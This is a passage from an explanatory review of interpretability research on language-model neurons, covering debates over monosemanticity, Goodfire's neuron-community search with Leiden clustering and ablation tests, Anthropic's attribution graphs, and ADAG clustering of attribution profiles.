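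He attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

The essay's most concrete evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which the circuits approach began. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller models covered broader concepts, such as all cars rather than one type of car, whereas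 under superposition they would be expected to combine unrelated concepts. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, highlights the essay's report that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

This would also explain some older results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained the image model AlexNet less well than principal components, which are directions that combine many neurons. AlexNet dates from 2012, so its neurons may be messy for the same architectural reasons. But results from image models may also not generalise to language models.

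*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on coverage in MIT Technology Review, collects several reactions to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

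The 90% figure is the easiest part to dispute because it depends on what counts as one job. A reader with enough freedom can find a link between almost any two triggers. Cammarata concedes that the number changes with the threshold for weak activations and with how broadly one defines "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Cammarata argues that the exact figure matters less than why things share a neuron. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the figure.

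Superposition and polysemanticity are also separate questions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways for a neuron to have several meanings without superposition, so refuting superposition would not prove that each neuron has only one meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

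If she is right, researchers could have clean neurons with misleading connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why. Units communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are units, so their directions must overlap, and two units can have a large weight between them even though they never interact on real text. Such weights look like parts of a circuit but are useless or harmful to the model. Turner and colleagues make this argument about learned features and still regard neurons as polysemantic, but it applies to neurons too, however clean, because they write to the same narrow stream. Researchers therefore have to see a connection in use to know whether it matters.

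### The choice of text

Any count of a neuron's meanings also depends on the text the researcher gave the model. M and R looked identical on baking sentences but differed on a train timetable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to both Goodfire publications. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behaviour, so a description that works on familiar text still needs to be tested on unfamiliar text. testingthewaters proposes using patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

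inneratom-ai found a related effect inside mixture-of-experts models. An expert's neurons look selective, in the sense that their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but only when one measures them on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. This might mean that training has given each expert specialised neurons. But in two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness therefore came from showing each neuron a narrow range of tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so Goodfire's results may not have the same problem.

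### Predicting what a neuron will do

Tigges and colleagues tested most directly whether a description of a neuron predicts when it fires. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because even a description as vague as "American politics" would rule out most random text.

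A harder test was to guess the neuron's activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted the guessed activations. For strong firings, this repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable. They could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions worked best for strong firings, which also had most of the influence on later computation.

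All three tests concern when a neuron fires and how strongly. They don't require predicting what the firing will do, because the model still uses the neuron's real output vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026) come closer to testing such predictions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by the passages that activate them, their descriptions and their J-lens readings, then added the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. This worked about as well as methods that need training. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

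A vector that has the expected effect at one strength may have a different effect at another. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how much of it is added. It also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so ordinary neurons may behave more predictably. But a neuron's contribution is also a fixed vector times a number, and a circuit adds many such contributions together. A researcher therefore can't assume that doubling an activation doubles its effect, or that neurons have the same effects together as they do separately.

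## A search across ten million prompts for neurons that are used together

If individual neurons are usable units, researchers still have to find out which of them work together. Most circuit studies so far began with a task a person had chosen, such as subject-verb agreement, and looked for the neurons behind it. In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire instead began by measuring which neurons were influential in Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. They grouped neurons that were repeatedly influential on the same prompts into what they call neuron communities, and only then examined what each community did.

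Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. The team added about 470,000 prompts in which they expected small groups of neurons to matter, including computer code, quiz questions, text that switches between languages and famous passages that the model might have memorised.

### Counting shared influence

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues scored every MLP neuron at the last token:

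score = | a × ∂ log p(top token) / ∂a |

where a is the neuron's activation and the top token is the one the model ranks first. This is attribution patching with a baseline of zero, so it works on any text. Because the score ignores the sign, a community may contain both neurons that promote the top token and neurons that hold it down.

They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 of 430,080 neurons per prompt. They left out the last two layers because influence there was spread over more neurons, even on a single prompt. They ranked neurons only within each layer, so if the gradient underestimates every neuron in a layer by the same factor, the same five are selected. But a layer with no effect on the prediction still supplies five neurons. As a check, they confirmed that the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included most of the arithmetic neurons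 that an earlier study had found there.

Each prompt added one to the joint count of each of the 11,175 pairs among its 150 neurons. After correcting for chance, the team drew an edge between two neurons if their z-score was at least 8 and their joint count at least 5, and used the z-score as the edge's weight. Seventeen neurons were in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts. The team called these "always on" and removed them from the communities after clustering.

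### Leiden clustering at six resolutions

*From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) showed that the Louvain algorithm, which some co-activation studies use, can produce disconnected communities. The algorithm moves one node at a time, and sometimes it moves a node that was the only link between two halves of a community. The halves may then keep the same label although nothing connects them. In the paper's experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected. In a graph of neurons, such a community would group two unrelated mechanisms as one.

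The Leiden algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Move single nodes between communities whenever this improves the overall score.
2. Look inside each community and split it into well-connected parts where necessary.
3. Treat each part as a single node and start again on the smaller graph.

Traag and colleagues prove that every community the Leiden algorithm produces is connected. The algorithm merges nodes partly at random, so two runs can give different communities.

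Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden with a quality function known as the Constant Potts Model:

H = Σ [ e − γ × n(n − 1)/2 ]

The sum is over communities, where e is the total edge weight inside a community, n is its number of neurons and γ is the resolution. A community has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, so it raises H only if the average weight of those pairs is above γ, counting a pair with no edge as zero. Modularity, the usual alternative, can merge small communities into larger ones. The Constant Potts Model avoids this, so it suits a search for groups of a few neurons.

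Take neurons M and R, which both promote "minutes", and neuron O, which responds to ovens and excites M and R. Suppose the z-scores are 300 for M and R, 90 for R and O, and 30 for M and O.

| Resolution γ | H with M, R and O together | H with M and R together, O alone | H with all three separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 324 | 268 | 0 |
| 64 | 228 | 236 | 0 |
| 512 | −1,116 | −212 | 0 |

At the lowest resolution, O is in the same community as the other two. At a resolution of 64 it is outside their community, and at 512 no community remains. O's role is the same at every resolution, so being in the same community doesn't show that neurons play the same role.

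The six resolutions were 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. In the formula used earlier for units A and B, the z-score equals the phi coefficient times the square root of the number of prompts. For ten million prompts, a z-score of 32 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01, and 1,024 to about 0.32. Even communities at the highest resolution can therefore contain neurons that are often influential without each other. A and B, whose z-score is about 26, would be joined by an edge but could not form a community by themselves at any of the six resolutions.

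The team had tried 14 resolutions from 0.25 to 2,048, and these six gave nearly as much coverage as all 14. They discarded communities with more than 128 neurons.

### Three tests on new prompts

So far, the search shows only that certain neurons tend to have high scores together. To test whether the communities affect the model's predictions, Shilov and colleagues took another ten million prompts and kept about 8.9 million after removing duplicates and making other exclusions. They tested a community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons was among the top five in its layer. In each test, they set neurons to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence between the intact model's prediction and the new one.

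| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the intact model is certain of the next token, the KL divergence is −log of the probability that the altered model gives that token. A divergence of 0.7 then means the probability falls to about 50%, and 0.2 means it falls to about 82%.

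Layer necessity rules out trivial passes of the sufficiency test. On many prompts, some layers' MLPs have little effect on the next token. Any group of neurons in those layers would pass the test, because removing the other neurons changes little.

The chosen layers can be some or all of the layers that the community occupies. The team listed those layers in order and tested every consecutive stretch of the list, so a community with neurons in six layers has 21 chances to pass on each prompt. Attention heads and all other layers keep running during each test. "Sufficient" therefore means that the community can replace the full set of MLP neurons in the chosen layers, though it may still depend on the rest of the model.

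All three tests use zero ablation, which *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* avoids because zeros can push a model outside its normal range. This is less of a concern when a community passes all three tests. The sufficiency and layer-necessity tests set nearly the same neurons to zero and differ only in whether they keep the community. If zeros alone had caused the damage in the layer-necessity test, keeping those few neurons would not have prevented it in the sufficiency test.

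### Six neurons for "an"

After "an", the next word nearly always begins with a vowel sound. One community of six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model follow this pattern. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential" with 75% probability. Removing the six neurons changes its top prediction to "crucial".

The full community passed the three tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in the article "an". This shows that the community is specific to "an", but not that it matters whenever "an" occurs. Shilov and colleagues therefore drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" at random, whether or not the community had passed on them, and intervened in the six layers:

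| Intervention | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all 86,016 neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's probability averaged 0.57 before any intervention, so removing the six neurons eliminated much of it. Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The median divergence was higher after removing the six than after removing nearly all the neurons in those layers. This suggests that some of the others raise the probability of words that don't fit "an", and that the six normally outweigh them. Removing the six made little difference on a small number of prompts, often set phrases such as "to give you an example", where other parts of the model presumably determine the next word.

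To see what each of the six neurons contributes, the team tested all 64 on/off combinations of them on 100 prompts that the community had passed. They kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers off, except for the always-on ones.

| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
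| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron has the strongest individual effect, but the other five still work without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting": the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another. The group is a larger version of the OR gate formed by M and R.

The same search also found a community for copying, made up of seven neurons in four layers between 23 and 27. Given a text about malware disguised as "Delta.exe" that ends in "should check the", the model predicts "Delta" with near certainty. Without these neurons, it predicts "location" instead. The same causal tests showed that, unlike the previous community, whose members are interchangeable, this one depends on a single neuron in layer 23. When the team removed only that neuron and kept the other six, the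 average KL divergence rose from 0.05 to 7.37. The copying community may work alongside induction heads, which also copy from earlier text, but the team did not test this.

### The kinds of behaviour found

A language model, gpt-5.6-terra, sorted the 5,281 communities that were found at resolution 256 and passed on at least ten held-out prompts. For each community, it received up to 100 of those prompts, with the predictions before and after removal.

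| Class | Example | Share of communities | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Promotes "each" in "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Holds down "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closes parentheses | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Promotes football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishes a word after its first letters | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Multiplies numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
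| Grammar | Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | Mixed effects | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The percentages give the share of prompts that at least one of these communities explains. There are few grammar communities, but each applies to a lot of text. There are three times as many topic communities, but they explain a fifth as many prompts.

Some communities respond to context. For example, the "each other" community promotes "each" only where the phrase is about to occur. Others seem to correct a bias. Removing the "fraction" community raises the probability the model gives to "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%. A multiplication community of 42 neurons is involved in explicit arithmetic, unit conversions and prime factorisation. When the team removed it, the model completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47.

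The classes also differ in depth. Token-suppression neurons are concentrated in the last layers searched, while the numbers community and others for retrieval and computation have most of their neurons around layers 17 to 22. Many communities are small, with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers, but some span about 15 layers.

Shilov and colleagues treat the labels as illustrations, because a language model may overlook inconsistencies or choose a label that is too broad. The classifier examined only prompts on which a community had passed the causal tests, so a label can describe those prompts well without predicting what the neurons do on others.

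### How much of the text the communities explain

The headline figure is that communities explain 10.3% of held-out prompts. "Explain" has a narrow meaning here, namely that at least one community passes all three tests in at least one layer. Stricter requirements give lower figures:

| Largest community allowed | Layers that one community must explain | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
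| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

The weakest requirement doesn't always test a group, because a community can pass in a single layer where it has only one neuron, and the intervention then involves only that neuron. Most of the coverage doesn't depend on such cases. On 8.7% of prompts, a community passes in four layers, which requires at least four neurons. Even on the 3.3% of prompts where a community explains twelve layers, the other twenty layers and all the attention heads remain unexplained.

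Searching at all 14 resolutions instead of only the best one, 256, nearly doubled coverage, from 5.7% of prompts to 10.4%. The best pair, 128 and 512, explained 8.1%. The team first chose the six resolutions using the same prompts on which they measured coverage, which could have inflated the result. They got the same six when they repeated the choice with only the prompts used to build the communities.

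### Influence compared with activity

The same pipeline can group neurons by how active they are, simply by changing the score that picks the top five in each layer. Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores in a smaller search over one million prompts. Everything after the scoring was the same, including the graph, the clustering method and the causal tests, and they measured coverage on 852,263 prompts. These are the results for up to 10,000 communities:

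| Score used to pick the top five neurons per layer | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient for the model's top token | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
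| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Communities with shuffled members | 2.91% |

All scores use absolute values. Taking the gradient of a different output made little difference, but leaving the gradient out of the score reduced coverage by more than two thirds, probably because the five most active neurons in a layer may, like neuron D, have little influence on the next token. Conversely, the gradient alone can give a high score to a neuron whose activation is close to zero, although setting that neuron to zero would change almost nothing.

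The shuffled communities come from exchanging members between the communities in the best run. Each neuron stayed in its layer and appeared as often as before, and each community kept its size. A neuron that can pass the tests alone in its layer would often still pass them after the exchange, so 2.91% is roughly the coverage possible without correct grouping. The gap between 2.91% and 9.94% is the best evidence that the communities contain neurons that belong together.

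Groups based on activity explained slightly less than the shuffled groups, but they were not worse than random neurons. The shuffled groups mix neurons from communities that had already passed the causal tests on at least one prompt, so the neurons are influential even though the combinations are wrong. Neurons drawn at random from the whole model would be a much weaker baseline.

The comparison shows that selecting the most active neurons is a poor substitute for selecting the most influential ones when looking for groups that control the next token. But it tests only one measure of co-activation, which keeps the five most active neurons in each layer and ignores the other 14,331. A method that used the correlations among all active neurons, or kept fifty per layer, might do better. The causal tests also measure only effects on the next token, so they would miss a group whose effects appear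 later in the text.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more favourable evidence, using a different pipeline. It builds graphs of learned features that are active together on particular prompts, such as requests to translate "love" into Spanish, French or German. It discards every feature that is active on more than 1% of text, then sets each connected group to zero to see whether the predictions change. For most combinations of a concept and a relation, only a few groups had a significant effect. Some groups found by co-activation did affect predictions, but it took interventions to tell them from the rest. This result doesn't conflict with the comparison of scores, which used different units, prompts and standards for success.

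### What the search can miss

Shilov and colleagues scored and changed neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions, and others may combine them at the equals sign. The search can find only those at the equals sign. It also leaves out attention heads, so it can't show how information reaches the community of neurons.

Leiden assigns each neuron to only one community at each resolution, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Combining the six resolutions allows some overlap, but a neuron with two unrelated uses can still be grouped with the partners from only one of them. Neurons with unrelated uses also have weaker edges. Suppose two neurons are each influential on 100,000 of ten million prompts, and one behaviour uses them together on 1,000 prompts. If their other uses are unrelated, they will coincide about 980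 more times by chance, for a joint count of about 1,980. The count expected from their overall frequencies is 1,000, so the z-score is about 31. That is well above the threshold for an edge, but the two neurons would not form a community by themselves even at the lowest of the six resolutions.

The choice of data also affected which communities the team found. A behaviour that rarely occurs in the prompts can't produce enough joint counts for the search to detect it. Many of the behaviours they found are frequent and have precise answers, such as grammatical agreement and closing brackets. They speculate that reserving a few neurons for such behaviours benefits a model by reducing interference from other functions. But frequent behaviours are also easier for the search to detect, and no experiment separates the two explanations. For these reasons, 10.3% is neither an estimate of how much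 of the model's behaviour depends on small groups of neurons nor an upper limit on it.

### Clustering the contexts first

The closest precedent is a pipeline from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which also searched ordinary text without a list of tasks. It clustered the texts before looking for the units involved:

1. Select places in a large collection of text where the model predicts the next token correctly and confidently, leaving out those where it could simply repeat an earlier pair of tokens.
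2. Describe each place by the model's internal state there, using activations, estimated effects or gradients.
3. Cluster the places, so that those with similar internal states fall together.
4. Find one circuit of learned features for each cluster, using gradient estimates of what happens to the next token when a feature is set to zero.

They applied this to Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and obtained thousands of circuits. The clustering followed *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), which had grouped 10,000 tokens by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its weights. If the model uses the same internal parts for two predictions, the gradients for those parts should be similar. Many of the clusters were coherent, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. But the method assumes that predicting each token takes only one skill, which the paper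 calls "likely unrealistic".

Marks and colleagues confirmed this problem when they examined the circuits of two clusters. Each combined several mechanisms, though it had seemed to represent only one. In the first cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb. Some features do this after words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and others after an object, as in "They asked us to". In the second, the model continues numbered lists, using both general features that go from any number to the next and narrow ones that recognise a particular number in a repeated pattern. Marks and colleagues left evaluating the clusters and their circuits as an open problem.

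A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when it mixes the mechanisms for two tasks. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks need different circuits. Of the edges in the combined circuit, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with a circuit found on the box questions, and 28% with both.

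Rai and colleagues therefore returned to clustering examples before searching for circuits. They scored every edge separately for each example, clustered the examples by which edges scored high, and searched for a circuit in each cluster. This worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In GPT-2 small, it produced seven clusters from two tasks, and no cluster contained examples from both. Within a single task, it separated two variants when neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For other pairs of variants, its clusters were not consistently better than random splits.

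Several neuron communities can pass the tests on the same prompt, so the method doesn't assume that each text has one mechanism. However, each neuron can belong to only one community at a given resolution. The edges between neurons in a community have no direction, like those in a co-activation graph, whereas the edges in Marks and colleagues' circuits are directed and represent estimates of how one feature affects another.

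## Grouping neurons by what drives them and what they change

A neuron community can contain neurons that do different jobs, as when O, the oven neuron, was grouped with M and R at the lowest resolution. To group M and R without O, a researcher has to compare what drives each neuron and what it changes. Two neurons share a role on a set of prompts if the same parts of the input activate them and they push the same outputs in the same direction.

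### Attribution graphs and supernodes

Researchers at Anthropic grouped units by role in 2025, though they did it by hand and used learned features instead of neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a feature of an ordinary transcoder, which helps to reconstruct the MLP output of a single layer, a cross-layer feature helps to reconstruct the outputs of its own layer and every later one. The reconstruction for layer ℓ is

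ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(k) holds the activations of the features at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds their output vectors for layer ℓ.

Cross-layer transcoders do some of the grouping automatically. Models often repeat a signal from layer to layer, and one cross-layer feature can stand for the whole chain. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in layer 1. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter path hides any real step-by-step process in the model. The replacement model is also approximate. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, it predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

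To study one prompt, they add the reconstruction errors back in and hold the attention weights and normalisation constant. The input to each feature is then a plain sum, with one term for each earlier node:

edge(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the weight from source to target. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidates for the next token. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the team merged nodes into supernodes.

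Their main example is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. The team treated them as one because only the word's first letter matters here and all three excite the same later nodes. In a text where capitalisation mattered, the three features might need to stay separate.

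Merging also compensates for features that are too narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so in this model only a group of features can have the role of promoting "during".

The team had no fixed rule for merging features. Depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, they grouped features that were active in similar contexts, had similar edges, or had similar effects on the output. They tried clustering features by their output vectors and by graph edges, but found no automatic method good enough. They didn't measure how coherent the groups were and left readers to judge. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

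Ameisen and colleagues tested supernodes by intervening on them, usually by reversing the sign of every activation in the group. Suppressing "Digital", for example, weakened the group that promotes "DA". But they point out that an effect on the next node is almost guaranteed, because the intervention acts through the same weights that define the edge. The informative effects are those further along, where the graph's predictions could be wrong.

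### The Texas circuit in neurons

The best-known attribution graph shows how a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, although "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's researchers found supernodes for these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

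They used RelP to score each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits, and kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. From these, they picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that match Anthropic's. To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group.

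| Group | Neurons | Layers | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes, to the capital of another state |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

The match with Anthropic's groups is less striking than Arora and colleagues suggest, even though the model and the units were different, because they knew the earlier graph and chose 23 neurons by their descriptions, leaving 234 unsorted. Their steering results are better evidence. When they suppressed two "Texas" neurons, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one, as expected if those neurons carry the identity of the state. This evidence is a little weaker because they were free to choose the multiplier, which gave them many chances to find the expected change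 for a group, and because a multiplier of −4 is far from anything the neurons do on this prompt.

In the strongest single result, changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of the same form. The neuron's description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

The names of the groups don't always fit what their neurons do elsewhere. The description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". Like the three features for "digital", the neurons in each group share a role on this question but not a general meaning.

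### Attribution profiles

ADAG, which Arora and colleagues published in April 2026, automates both the grouping and the labelling. It starts from circuits that RelP has already found, one for each prompt in a dataset, and gives every neuron in them an attribution profile with two parts:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = a × ∂(logit of j)/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation and xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token of the prompt. The first part estimates how much of the activation comes from each input token, and the second how much the neuron adds to each of the five likeliest next tokens.

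Researchers more often describe a neuron by the words it fires on and the tokens its output vector directly promotes, but Arora and colleagues found that this can miss a lot. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer, and the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. Early neurons also affect predictions further on in the text. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time.

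ADAG compares two neurons by computing the cosine similarity of their input attributions, I, and of their output contributions, O. It sets any negative similarity to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2IO / (I + O)

If either similarity is zero, so is S.

Suppose neurons Y and Z both respond to the Dallas question. Y gets 2 units of activation from "Dallas" and 1 from "capital", while Z gets 3 and 1. The cosine similarity of their inputs is

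(2 × 3 + 1 × 1) / (√5 × √10) = 0.99

Y adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and 1 to that of "Texas". Z subtracts 1 from "Austin" and 2 from "Texas". The similarity of their outputs is

(3 × −1 + 1 × −2) / (√10 × √5) = −0.71

The table compares this pair with three others. This kind of clustering algorithm needs non-negative similarities, so using a simple average also requires either setting negative averages to zero or rescaling all averages from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1.

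| Pair | Inputs | Outputs | Simple average | Rescaled average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y and Z | 0.99 | −0.71 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Same inputs, unrelated outputs | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Different inputs, similar outputs | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Fairly similar in both | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Y and Z oppose each other, but either average partly hides this because their inputs match closely. An algorithm might therefore put them in one group, and switching that group off would remove both a push towards "Austin" and a push away from it. The harmonic mean gives the pair no similarity.

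ADAG then averages S over the prompts whose circuits contain both neurons. If there are none, it sets their similarity to zero. Because R is missing from the circuit for "The train leaves in 20", adding more train sentences to the dataset would not change the similarity of M and R. The two neurons that promote "minutes", one in recipes and the other in railway timetables, would have a similarity of zero because they never belong to the same circuit.

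The last step is spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix S of all the pairwise similarities and computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where I is now the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to the others. The researcher chooses a number of groups, k. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. Dividing by D is known as normalising, and it discourages the algorithm from making one huge group and many tiny ones.

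### How much the harmonic mean helps

Arora and colleagues compared ways of clustering the neurons from their 50 questions about capitals. They counted two neurons in the same group as an opposing pair if their contributions to every output had opposite signs. They also measured how much group sizes varied, using the standard deviation of group size divided by the mean.

| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 groups | Opposing pairs, 64 groups | Variation in size, 64 groups |
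|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean, normalised) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.39 |
| Average with negatives set to zero, normalised | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| Rescaled average, normalised | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.54 |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 1.3% | 11.7% | 3.05 |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 14.4% | 10.3% | 4.16 |
| Ward clustering on the joined profiles | 14.6% | 12.4% | 5.18 |
| Ordinary spectral clustering on the joined profiles | 20.2% | 22.5% | 7.12 |

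ADAG had at most 0.1% opposing pairs, compared with 10% to 22% for the three simple baselines at the bottom. The harmonic mean explains only a small part of that gap. A simple average in the same pipeline also had 1.5% or less, whereas the harmonic mean without normalisation had 11.7% with 64 groups. That version's groups were very uneven. When one group contains a large share of the neurons, most of the counted pairs come from that group, and many of them will be neurons that have little in common.

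The groups are also poorly separated. A silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group. ADAG scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. Many neurons were therefore almost as similar to a neighbouring group as to their own, even though Arora and colleagues calculated the score from the same profiles they had used for the clustering. This suggests that the roles of neurons in this circuit overlap.

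### Removing one group at a time

Arora and colleagues set each group to zero on individual questions to find out what it does. They used 64 groups, and their results for the Dallas question include 25 of them. The intact model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| Label of the group removed | Probability of "Austin" | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Below 0.3% | "Texas", 93.4% |
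| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | "Oklahoma", 22.1% |
| Capital city initiation | 87.9% | "Texas", 9.3% |
| Not southern capitals | 98.4% | "Texas", 1.2% |
| Any of the other 21 | 94.1% to 96.9% | At most 2.8% |

The top two results resemble the hand-made Texas circuit. Without the first group, the model identifies the state but doesn't produce its capital. Without "Dallas Texas", it identifies the state less confidently, and its next most likely answers are "Oklahoma", which could be the start of "Oklahoma City", and "Atlanta".

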